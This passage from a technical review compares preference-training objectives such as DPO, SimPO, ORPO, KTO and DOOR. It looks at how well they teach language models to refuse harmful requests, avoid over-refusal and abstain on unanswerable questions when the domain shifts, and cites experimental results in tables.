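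The averages combine very different results from individual models. With IPO, attack success ranged from 9.9% for Llama-3.1 to 34.9% for OLMo-3, although their reference models had similar rates (39.1% and 44.1%). Llama-3.1 trained with IPO also had an over-refusal rate of only 2.5%, so a bounded margin doesn't always prevent a model from learning to refuse.

Suan's results also show that a model need not give up much on harmless requests to become safer on harmful ones. Its loss has a reference-free preference term and a separate penalty:

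L_Suan = −log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) + τ) + β · Σ_y log cosh(Δ(y)/2),

where the sum covers the two responses in the pair. The function log cosh is zero at zero and grows in both directions, so the penalty applies whether a response becomes more or less likely. In the malware example, Δ is +1 for the refusal and −3 for the compliant answer, which gives a total penalty of 0.98 before multiplication by β. If both log-probabilities fall by 5, it rises to 4.63, whereas DPO's loss doesn't change. The penalty still says nothing about responses outside the data.

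This difference changed the effect of β. On Llama-3.1, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that raising β in Suan steadily brought the model closer to the reference, while changing it in DPO and SafeDPO did not predictably limit drift. At β = 0.01, DPO's answers degenerated so badly that attack success no longer measured safety. Yixin Liu, Pengfei Liu and Arman Cohan similarly found in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that DPO worked best around β = 0.1 and worse at both extremes.

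The steady trend in the Mistral experiment does not contradict this. Huang, Li and colleagues tested a narrow range of β, from 0.05 to 0.20, and measured confidence on trivia questions. The Llama experiment included a much smaller β and measured drift from the reference model. Neither study shows that a particular β produces a particular distance from the reference model on new prompts.

The comparison favors Suan in one respect, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using three of the benchmarks on which they later reported results, but ran the other methods with the default settings from those methods' original papers. All the methods used the same learning rate. IPO's weak effect on harmful compliance might therefore come from its particular target or learning rate rather than from having a fixed target.

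### SimPO and DPO across many settings

A wider search over settings gives a different view of the reference model's role. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3 Medium on safety preferences from SafeRLHF and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF. Both datasets cover safety and helpfulness, but their examples come from different sources. A separate reward model scored the answers, so the results measure general response quality rather than refusal rates.

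They compared DPO, SimPO and a length-normalized version of DPO, which they call LN-DPO:

L_LN-DPO = −log σ(β · Δ(y_w)/|y_w| − β · Δ(y_l)/|y_l|).

LN-DPO and SimPO both average over tokens, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the reference model. The remaining difference is that SimPO uses a fixed target margin γ, while the corresponding quantity in LN-DPO varies from pair to pair with how strongly the reference model favors the preferred response.

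Each method's best run gave these results:

| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward-model score | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Average response length, in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| Answers that outscored the SFT model's | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |

The three methods had similar scores, and SimPO ended closer to the SFT model in KL divergence than DPO did, even though its loss has no reference model. Much of that difference comes from response length, because the KL divergence is summed over tokens. Dividing it by average length gives a rough per-token drift of about 0.46 for DPO, 0.47 for SimPO and 0.40 for LN-DPO, so SimPO drifted about as much as DPO per token and LN-DPO drifted least.

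The methods differed more when the settings were not ideal. DPO's best run won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO's best run. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the runs at each method's 75th percentile, DPO won 44.3%. SimPO and LN-DPO also had higher average scores than DPO across the search. A developer who could do only a few training runs would therefore have had a better chance of a good result with either of them.

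Among the best 10% of runs, DPO had a lower KL divergence than the other two, but only because many DPO runs had learned little beyond the SFT model. A low KL divergence can therefore mean either that training preserved a good disposition or that it failed to teach one. Lowering β improved DPO's average score but made the results more variable, and 0.05 gave the best balance. The lowest β gave the worst results in the Mistral experiment, where the aim was to avoid damaging the model's confidence on facts rather than to improve its answers, as it was here.

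The search covered 24 combinations of SimPO's β and γ, compared with five values of β for DPO and six for LN-DPO, each tried with various learning rates and lengths of training. SimPO therefore had more chances to produce a good result, and the best of many runs tends to look better even if the method is not. Ahrabian and colleagues warn that SimPO's lack of a reference model could cause larger drift and hurt performance on other tasks, but they leave tests of this to future work.

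### ORPO with a separate SFT stage and a β

To compare ORPO with DPO from the same starting point, Gorbatovski and colleagues first gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a separate SFT stage. They then dropped ORPO's supervised term and trained only on its odds-ratio term. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests:

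| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO from the base model, with supervised term | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO with supervised term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO without supervised term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Adding an SFT stage did not help ORPO while the supervised term remained in the loss. Removing that term brought ORPO close to DPO. The supervised term protects against displacement, but here it hindered preference learning. These benchmarks do not show whether it would help the model keep refusing in a new domain.

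The other change was to multiply ORPO's log-odds by a coefficient β:

L = −log σ( β · log odds(y_w) − β · log odds(y_l) ).

This β sets how quickly a pair loses influence as its odds ratio grows. It does not tie the model to a reference, but it can limit drift indirectly by changing the size of the updates. An untuned β can make a method look far worse than it is. Tuning it raised ORPO's win rate by about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 7 points on Reddit summaries. It raised the summary win rate of ASFT, a related loss that also uses odds, by 43.4 points.

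After tuning, Gorbatovski and colleagues examined two factors that might explain the remaining differences between the methods. The first was whether the score is a log-ratio to the reference model or log-odds. The second was whether the loss compares two responses (pairwise) or evaluates each separately (pointwise). DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, while four other methods, including ASFT, are pointwise.

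The type of score made no consistent difference, but the pairwise form helped in some settings. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard, and the four pointwise methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the form made no difference, all four pairwise methods would outscore all four pointwise ones by chance one time in 70, or 1.4% of the time. Mistral-7B showed the same separation, but results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were mixed. On Reddit summaries, where nearly every method won more than 90% of comparisons, the pairwise form gave no advantage.

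Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together. Such shifts don't affect a pairwise loss, so training can concentrate on pairs in the wrong order. But for the same reason, the probabilities of both responses can fall without increasing DPO's loss. This property helps with chat quality, but it may leave a refusal less protected.

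Their results hint that a reference model may help most when the starting model has had little fine-tuning. When the SFT stage used only 1% to 5% of its usual data, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods. With 10% of the data, all the methods reached at least 95% of their full performance. However, this test also measured chat quality.

### KL distance and forgetting

Even if β controls drift poorly, the drift itself might predict forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge and skills. Reinforcement learning and SFT could reach similar performance on the new task, but SFT caused much more forgetting.

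The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on prompts from the new task, which can be measured without data from earlier tasks. This divergence, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over responses from the base model π_ref. The KL penalty in RLHF runs in the opposite direction and averages over responses from the trained model π.

The first test of the idea used a small image network. The network learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize clothing, and then trained further on digits alone. For an image of an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways, some closer to its starting point than others. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. KL divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%, and measures of how far the network's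 parameters had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% figure without mentioning that it comes from the image network.

An additional experiment suggests that KL divergence itself affects forgetting and is not just a side effect of the training method. For the digit task, the researchers calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, while SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning. The training targets therefore mattered more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

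To find out why reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Learns only from correct responses | Also learns from incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside data | SFT | SimPO |
| The model's own responses | Reinforcement learning on correct responses | GRPO |

The two methods in the bottom row forgot less and had lower KL divergence. SimPO behaved much like SFT, so learning from bad responses did not by itself prevent forgetting. On-policy data, sampled from the model being trained, reduced it. This test provides little evidence about the value of a reference model in the loss, because it included no reference-based method that learns from fixed data. The paper's formula for SimPO also omits length normalization, which makes it closer to CPO's preference term with a fixed target margin.

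*Retaining by Doing* (2025), a concurrent study, found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across its models, methods and datasets, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with the drop on other tasks, which means it accounted for about 27% of the variation in that drop. Some models with a larger KL divergence forgot less than models with a smaller one. The percentage is not strictly comparable with the one from Shenfeld and colleagues, who fitted a curve, because *Retaining by Doing* reports a linear correlation and estimates KL divergence from only 100 examples. Still, the weaker result means that KL divergence predicts forgetting only roughly.

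Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals or abstention, and the correlation in *Retaining by Doing* pools all the tasks outside the training target, so it does not isolate refusals. A model could keep its knowledge of science while losing its tendency to refuse, and these results do not establish whether KL divergence predicts that kind of loss during later training.

### What a fair comparison must tune

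For a fair comparison of objectives, every method must start from the same SFT model and use the same preference data, with its learning rate, training length and coefficients tuned separately. Using the same β for every method is not enough, because β plays different roles in different losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. Every method should also get the same number of tuning trials, including methods with two coefficients, such as SimPO.

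Researchers should choose the final settings by performance on held-out examples from the training domain. Choosing them by scores in the new domain would use information that a developer facing an unforeseen shift would not have.

One score per method also doesn't show the trade-off between learning a new task and retaining old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention of old abilities at each level of performance on the new task. The equivalent for harmlessness would be to compare over-refusal at the same rate of harmful compliance. In the Suan experiment, DPO had less harmful compliance than IPO but more over-refusal, so a single run of each can't show which loss offers the better trade-off.

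Comparisons of objectives should include measured KL divergence from the reference model, using the trained model's own responses to both familiar and new prompts. Reporting it per token as well as per response would keep shorter answers from being mistaken for closer adherence to the reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues come closest to this standard because they match starting points, tune broadly and plot quality against KL divergence. But their tests cover chat, summaries and mathematics, so the results don't show which objective best preserves refusals in a new domain.

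## Controlled comparisons of harmlessness and helpfulness in new domains

Karouzos and colleagues compared six training methods on tasks where the test domain differed from the training domain. SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, are online methods, which train on the model's own responses. The researchers applied these methods to two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and tested three shifts:

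| Task | Training domain | New domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Cybercrime requests | Requests involving violence or physical harm | Share of responses that OpenAI's moderation system considers safe |
| Summaries | Reddit posts | News articles | Share that GPT-5-nano prefers to a human-written summary |
| Advice | Engineering questions | Cooking questions | Share that GPT-5-nano prefers to a human answer |

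The experiments varied the data as well as the loss. Some runs used only data from the training domain and applied preference training either after an SFT stage or directly to the base model. Other runs added material from the new domain. In the most effective version, which the paper calls pseudo-labeling, a larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered prompts from the new domain. Its answers served as the preferred responses, and the dataset's original responses as the dispreferred ones.

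### From cybercrime to violence

Before this training, Llama scored 38.4% on cybercrime and 32.9% on violence, and OLMo scored 35.9% and 48.2%. After SFT on the cybercrime data, violence scores were only 39% to 42%, a small gain for Llama and, if the range covers both models, a loss for OLMo. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that learning to refuse cybercrime requests does not carry over to violence.

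The cybercrime data may not have taught refusal well, which would limit how much refusal could transfer to other domains. When GRPO used a reward model trained on these data, it scored just 43.9% on cybercrime itself and 39.5% on violence. The preferred responses in the data could still be partly compliant.

The differences between objectives were largest on OLMo:

| Training of OLMo-3-7B | Cybercrime | Violence |
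|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| DPO on cybercrime pairs, no SFT | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| KTO on cybercrime data, no SFT | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| SFT on the larger model's answers to violence prompts | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 74.5% | 63.1% |
| The same SFT, then KTO or ORPO | Above 95% | Above 95% |

When the training data covered only cybercrime, KTO beat DPO by 18 points on violence and 19 points on cybercrime. Neither method scored lower on violence than on cybercrime. KTO therefore seems to have improved safety more than DPO overall, without making it transfer better.

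Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO benefited from learning from single labels. The lack of an SFT stage may also have contributed, since skipping it hurt DPO but not KTO in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests. Learning rates are another possible factor. The appendix to Karouzos and colleagues' paper lists 1 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO and ORPO but 8 × 10⁻⁷ for KTO, whereas the main text gives 1 × 10⁻⁶ for all three. If the appendix is right, DPO's rate was more than 12 times KTO's, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a higher rate for KTO than for DPO.

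DPO also weakened safe behavior that SFT had already taught. After SFT on the larger model's answers, OLMo was safe on nearly all prompts from both domains, but adding DPO lowered its score on the violence prompts by 32 points. The learning rate alone does not explain the drop, because the appendix lists the same rate for ORPO, which kept its score above 95%. ORPO's supervised term probably helped, since it keeps rewarding refusals. KTO has no such term, but it may have changed the model less because its learning rate was much lower.

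The preference pairs may explain the damage, because the dispreferred response was whatever the dataset originally contained, which could also be a safe reply. Razin and colleagues saw likelihood displacement reduce refusals when a model was trained to prefer one safe reply to another. The damage also depended on the model. On Llama, with the same kind of data, every method except PPO scored above 95% on violence and above 99% on cybercrime.

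The scores after SFT also show that harmlessness can transfer between these topics. The training prompts in those runs concerned violence, yet OLMo scored 99.8% on cybercrime, the unfamiliar domain. The larger model had instructions to decline firmly and suggest safe alternatives, so its answers gave the smaller models much clearer examples than the original pairs. The quality of the refusals may therefore have mattered more than the distance between the topics. Training on the larger model's answers to cybercrime prompts, then testing on violence, would separate the two explanations. Karouzos and colleagues ran that kind of control for summaries.

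The safety score does not measure over-refusal, so some of the highest-scoring models may also refuse many harmless requests.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In the summary experiment, most methods improved Llama's news summaries even though they trained only on Reddit data:

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit score | News score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 |
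| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 |

The gap between Reddit and news scores was 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO, which leads Karouzos and colleagues to call offline methods brittle. But DPO, PPO and GRPO scored almost equally on news. DPO raised the SFT model's score by 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so most of its improvement carried over. DPO was the best of the three for someone who needs summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles.

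PPO scored higher on news than on Reddit, but only because its Reddit score fell 15 points below the SFT model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to forgetting and to PPO's known instability. They attribute GRPO's small gap to online training, which does not repeat a fixed set of preferences. The responses used for training change as the model changes, and a KL penalty limits how far the model moves. That could explain why GRPO gained only 3 points on Reddit, but not why it gained 23 on news, since its training prompts came from Reddit.

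The researchers also measured how varied the summaries were by sampling 16 for each news article and computing one minus their average similarity in meaning. The SFT model scored 0.46, KTO 0.41, GRPO 0.35, ORPO 0.32, DPO 0.24 and PPO 0.21. Online training therefore did not consistently preserve variety better than offline training.

The advice experiment provides little evidence about objectives because training barely changed the scores. On cooking questions, the judge preferred the untrained Llama model's answer to the human one 61.4% of the time. This figure was 60.1% after SFT on engineering questions and 61.5% after adding DPO. Excluding answers they rated as ties, human raters agreed with the judge 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. Differences of a point or two on this task are therefore not informative.

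### Data from the new domain

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters more than the choice of objective. Their main evidence comes from runs in which the 70-billion-parameter model wrote summaries in one domain or the other:

| Source of the preferred summaries | Method | Reddit score | News score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, Reddit posts | SFT | 72.41 | 44.15 |
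| Larger model, Reddit posts | SFT, then DPO | 90.52 | 62.88 |
| Larger model, news articles | SFT | 95.70 | 83.37 |
| Larger model, news articles | SFT, then DPO | 95.79 | 78.50 |

Training on news articles instead of Reddit posts raised the news score by 39 points for SFT and 16 for DPO. DPO led SFT by about 20 points when both were trained on Reddit data, but with news data the objectives differed by less than 5 points. KTO scored 83.0, ORPO 82.4 and DPO, the lowest, 78.5. Training on a tenth of the news data gave scores within 2 points of those from the full set.

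Matching the test domain can't be the whole explanation, however, because the models that learned from news summaries also did better on Reddit posts. With SFT, they scored 95.70 there, compared with 72.41 for models that learned from the same large model's summaries of Reddit posts. The news summaries must have had some other quality that raised the judge's scores, such as more detail.

The smaller models clearly learned some surface form. About 10% of their news summaries followed a stock pattern in which "the article discusses" a subject and "the author argues" a point. The larger model used this pattern almost as often. It appeared in only about 0.2% of human summaries, but the win rate did not penalize the models for using it.

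Another experiment varied the order of training. SFT on news and then on Reddit gave a news score of 56.4, while the reverse order gave 35.2. Karouzos and colleagues infer that early exposure to news lays a stable foundation. A simpler reading is that the second SFT stage did very little, since in both domains each model scored within 2 points of a model that had only the first stage.

DPO on Reddit pairs also had almost no effect when it directly followed SFT on news. With a stage of SFT on Reddit in between, the final model scored 91.9 on Reddit and 65.6 on news. This was better than any other DPO run above that has both scores and didn't use the larger model's summaries. The result fits Rafailov and colleagues' advice to fine-tune on the preferred responses before DPO.

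### Harmful compliance on other safety datasets

A more general kind of shift is a move to prompts from another dataset. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO under this shift, scoring the models on safety, factual accuracy, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (offering constructive guidance while refusing a harmful request).

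All four methods started from the same version of LLaMA-7B, which had been through SFT on general instructions. The training data combined 9,686 general examples with 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response. Such pairs give a clearer signal than pairs in which both responses may be unsafe. The safety tests used new prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and two other datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The offline methods were also run on Qwen2.

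The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer, according to Llama-3.1-70B. This judge agreed with human raters on 98.4% of such cases.

| Method | LLaMA, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA, BeaverTails | LLaMA, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 7.3% | 42.4% | 42.1% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
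| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 1.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 10.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |

Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and PPO are the safest methods holds only for LLaMA. On Qwen2, KTO was much safer than DPO. In both models, whichever of DPO and KTO did better on the training dataset also did better on the new ones. Much of the difference on new prompts may therefore come from how well each method taught refusal during training, as in the cybercrime experiment.

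The comparison between PPO and KTO is more revealing. On LLaMA, they gave harmful answers at similar rates on PKU-SafeRLHF, with KTO slightly ahead, but on DataAdvisor KTO gave harmful answers 17 times as often as PPO. This is some of the best evidence that two methods can perform similarly in the training domain and differ outside it. It also agrees with earlier work, cited by Janiak and colleagues, in which RLHF with PPO generalized better than SFT.

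Differences other than the loss could also explain PPO's advantage. PPO's learning rate was ten times KTO's, and it was the only method whose coefficient the researchers tuned. They set its KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply beyond that. PPO also relied on a reward model, but using that model alone to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model still left 73.9% of the answers on DataAdvisor harmful.

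ORPO had the highest rate of harmful answers in every column. Janiak and colleagues suggest that its supervised term makes it behave like SFT. The SFT model gave harmful answers to 91.3% of the DataAdvisor prompts, but it had seen no safety data, so this result does not show how SFT on safe responses would generalize. ORPO's weak push against dispreferred responses could still be part of the problem, since a stronger push seemed to help models answer unfamiliar prompts in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

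ORPO is also the only method in the table without a reference model. Testing SimPO, which has neither a reference model nor a supervised term, would help separate the effects of the two features, but neither SimPO nor CPO appears in these comparisons of harmlessness. The nearest evidence is the search by Ahrabian and colleagues, in which SimPO and DPO scored about equally on a second safety dataset, but the scores measured general response quality rather than refusal.

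The LLaMA models rarely refused harmless prompts, with false refusal rates of 5.2% or less for all four preference methods. However, this was an easy test of over-refusal because the prompts were ordinary instructions, not harmless requests that look dangerous.

The other measures show that parts of a disposition can transfer to different degrees. These are the shares of LLaMA's responses that the judge rated at least as good as a reference answer:

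| Method | Proactivity, PKU-SafeRLHF | Proactivity, DataAdvisor | Factual accuracy, training dataset | Factual accuracy, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 94.0% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| PPO | 67.2% | 32.8% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| KTO | 86.3% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 66.9% |
| ORPO | 72.8% | 19.2% | 77.6% | 62.1% |

PPO still refused nearly all the harmful requests in DataAdvisor, but its refusals compared much less favorably with the reference answers than they did on PKU-SafeRLHF. The DataAdvisor references may account for some of that drop. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote them, and Janiak and colleagues describe them as highly detailed and proactive.

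DPO's higher proactivity came with longer responses. On AlpacaEval, the judge rated DPO's answers at least as concise as the reference 25.6% of the time, compared with 56.1% for PPO. Longer answers leave more room for guidance after a refusal, but they add unnecessary material to ordinary replies.

### DPO's weakening push toward refusal

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusals. They reason that its push toward the refusal weakens as the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer grows, even when the margin has grown only because the harmful answer has become less likely.

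Suppose β is 0.5 and, since training began, the refusal's log-probability has not changed while the harmful answer's has fallen by 12. The margin is then 6, and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.0025. DPO has almost stopped pushing the model toward the refusal, even though the refusal is no more likely than it was at the start.

They also point to the risk of likelihood displacement.

Their alternative, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), trains the two behaviors separately:

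L_DOOR = −log π(y_w|x) − (2/β) · log σ(−β · Δ(y_l)).

The supervised part of DOOR's objective trains the model to refuse, always with full weight. The other part lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model, and its effect weakens as that answer becomes less likely. DOOR also trains on examples in which the model has already begun an unsafe answer and must switch to a refusal.

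Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on harmful requests from two collections, and added ordinary instructions so that the models would keep their general abilities. The attack figures below are averages over two automated jailbreak methods on HarmBench, which was not in the training data. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

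| Training | Attack success, Llama | Over-refusal, Llama | Attack success, Gemma | Over-refusal, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 40.9% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| SFT | 14.0% | 39.6% | 8.8% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 13.6% | 45.6% | 9.8% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 9.4% | 40.7% | 6.1% | 40.7% |

DPO and SFT were almost equally robust on the new benchmark. The gradient argument fits that result less well than it fits the results for attacks resembling the extra refusal examples. Those attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time against DPO and 7.1% against SFT on Llama, and 6.0% and 1.0% on Gemma. DPO also refused more harmless prompts than SFT in both models.

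The SFT runs used the same kind of extra refusal examples as DOOR, so the two differ mainly in that DOOR also trains against harmful answers. This addition lowered attack success by about a third on both models, with little change in over-refusal. The result supports the idea that learning from bad responses helps refusals generalize, provided the loss also keeps rewarding good ones. However, DOOR resisted multi-turn attacks only slightly better than the original Llama model, with attack success of 48.9% compared with 52.1%.

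The more robust models also had higher KL divergence from the original on harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO changed mainly the first few tokens, while SFT with the extra examples changed later tokens as well.

### Answer formats, code and Hausa

Experiments on other tasks give conflicting results for DPO. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *METIS-SPECS* that DPO generalized better than SFT. They trained a vision-language model to reason in one answer format, then asked it to use a different one. With equal amounts of data, SFT learned the training format fastest, but DPO did better on the unfamiliar format. DPO with a supervised term generalized best overall.

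Chen and colleagues measured generalization by comparing each score with the starting model's score in the same setting. If G_in is the gain on the training format and G_out the gain on the new one, their measure is

5 · G_in · G_out / (4 · G_in + G_out).

A method that gains 20 points on the training format and 5 on the new one scores 5.9, while a method that gains 10 on both scores 10. Unlike the generalization gap, this measure does not penalize a method for a new task that was harder from the start.

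DPO did far worse than SFT in code completion. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, trained models to fill a gap in a program without inventing functions or variables. The preferred completion was the code that a developer had actually written, and the dispreferred one was a plausible error from a stronger model. SFT used only the preferred half of the 100,000 pairs, while DPO and ORPO used both halves. On a separate benchmark of such gaps, the models matched the developer's code exactly at these rates:

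| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 42.9% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 61.7% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 24.2% |

Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse to models writing past the end of the gap. To check, they cut each completion to the correct number of lines. For the larger DPO model, this raised the average character-level similarity to the correct code from 0.36 to 0.62, so overrunning was part of the problem. But exact matches rose only to 25.8%, which leaves most of the failures unexplained. Some of these may come from extra text on the last line, which the cut did not remove.

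Displacement is another possible cause. It is most likely when the two responses in a pair are similar, and many of these pairs differed by a single name or argument. ORPO learned from the same pairs without collapsing, which again suggests that adding a supervised term helps.

SFT alone produced some transfer to C++ and TypeScript, neither of which appeared in the training set. The larger model's exact-match rate rose from 27.2% to 67.2% in C++ and from 32.1% to 43.3% in TypeScript.

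In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO for refusals in Hausa, a language with little training data. They translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and corrected 3,000 of them by hand. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either the corrected examples or the full set, and tested it on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Another AI model judged the responses and rated the quality of their Hausa from 0 to 1.

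| Training | Refusal of harmful prompts | False refusals | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected data | 100% | 40.5% | 0.238 |
| SFT, then DPO, corrected data | 100% | 11.0% | 0.023 |
| SFT, all data | 100% | 24.5% | 0.350 |
| SFT, then DPO, all data | 100% | 11.0% | 0.036 |

The refusal rate is useless for comparing these models, because even the untrained model scored 100%. Its Hausa was so poor that it often failed to engage with the prompt. SFT made the refusals more fluent but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. DPO removed most of those false refusals, but also nearly all the improvement in fluency.

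Lemofouet and colleagues interpret this as SFT teaching a model how to refuse and DPO teaching it when to refuse. But the DPO models were very close to the untrained model on every measure in the table. Their helpfulness on harmless prompts was also similar, at 25.5% and 23.5%, compared with 25.6% before training. DPO may therefore have undone much of what SFT taught, both good and bad, instead of teaching the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

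## Controlled comparisons of abstention on unfamiliar questions

A request for malware is harmful whichever model receives it, but the right response to a factual question depends on whether the model can answer it correctly. A model that can correctly name the author of an obscure novel should do so, and one that can't should respond that it doesn't know. Examples that teach one of these models to be honest would teach the other to withhold a correct answer or make up a name.

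The examples also let a model learn shortcuts, such as saying "I don't know" more often whatever the question, or declining a whole topic. If most of the unanswerable questions in a dataset concern minor footballers, a model that declines all questions about football fits the data almost as well as a model that declines only the ones it can't answer. Such shortcuts can look like good judgment until the topic changes, which may be one reason scores on AbstentionBench vary so widely between datasets.

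Other questions have no answer for any model, because the prompt lacks the necessary information or the outcome is random. Researchers can label these as unanswerable without checking what each model knows, which makes it easier to compare training objectives.

### Questions that an image cannot answer

Suresh and colleagues trained three vision-language models with SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO on 10,000 examples. They then tested the models on 900 new questions from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that the accompanying image does not give enough evidence to answer. The table shows the refusal rates before training and the change in percentage points afterward.

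| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal rate) | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| SFT | +73.8 (70.7 to 76.7) | +63.8 (60.2 to 67.2) | +60.2 (56.9 to 63.5) |
| ORPO | +70.0 (66.9 to 73.1) | +60.8 (57.4 to 64.1) | +59.6 (56.4 to 62.8) |
| DPO | +26.6 (23.5 to 29.6) | +4.6 (2.7 to 6.4) | +54.0 (51.1 to 57.0) |
| SimPO | +6.1 (4.2 to 8.1) | +1.1 (−0.2 to 2.4) | +4.2 (2.2 to 6.3) |

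The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers calculated by resampling whole images instead of single questions because the 900 questions share 176 images. The intervals reflect the choice of test images but not differences between training runs.

SFT and ORPO, the two methods that directly reward a high probability for the refusal, had the largest and most consistent effects. DPO did almost as well on Qwen but raised refusals by less than 5 points on InternVL3-8B. The use of a reference model can't explain this pattern, because ORPO and SimPO both lack one, yet ORPO did better than DPO and SimPO did worse.

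Training settings may explain part of this result. SimPO seems to have changed the models very little in any respect. On 650 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects, SimPO changed whether the answer was correct on only 2 to 8 questions per model, compared with 38 to 70 for SFT. A higher learning rate might have increased SimPO's effect on refusals. Suresh and colleagues caution that these methods change many behaviors at once, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

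Some of the added refusals were mixed responses, in which a model both refuses and attempts an answer. InternVL3-2B's refusal rate of 83.9% after ORPO may include many of these, so clean refusals could make up as little as 51% of its responses. With DPO, mixed responses reached 24.1% on Qwen but only 1.0% on InternVL3-8B, where DPO had barely raised refusals. Leaving out the mixed responses does not change the ranking of the methods.

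Suresh and colleagues checked for over-refusal by asking each trained model to describe each of the 176 images. No model refused, which suggests a true refusal rate below about 2%. MMMU accuracy changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, and every confidence interval included zero. These results make a general habit of refusing unlikely. But the experiment did not match unanswerable questions, such as a dog's name, with similar answerable ones, such as the color of its collar. A model that had learned to recognize the style of MoHoBench questions could have passed both checks.

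That shortcut is plausible for at least one type of question. About a third of the test questions (305 of 900) were subjective or philosophical, which a model can often recognize from the wording alone. InternVL3-2B refused only 1.3% of these before training. After SFT it refused 789 of the 900 questions. Only 595 questions were of other types, so at least 194 of those it refused were subjective or philosophical. The test used new images but the same types of question as training, so a high refusal rate does not show that the model had learned to check the image for evidence.

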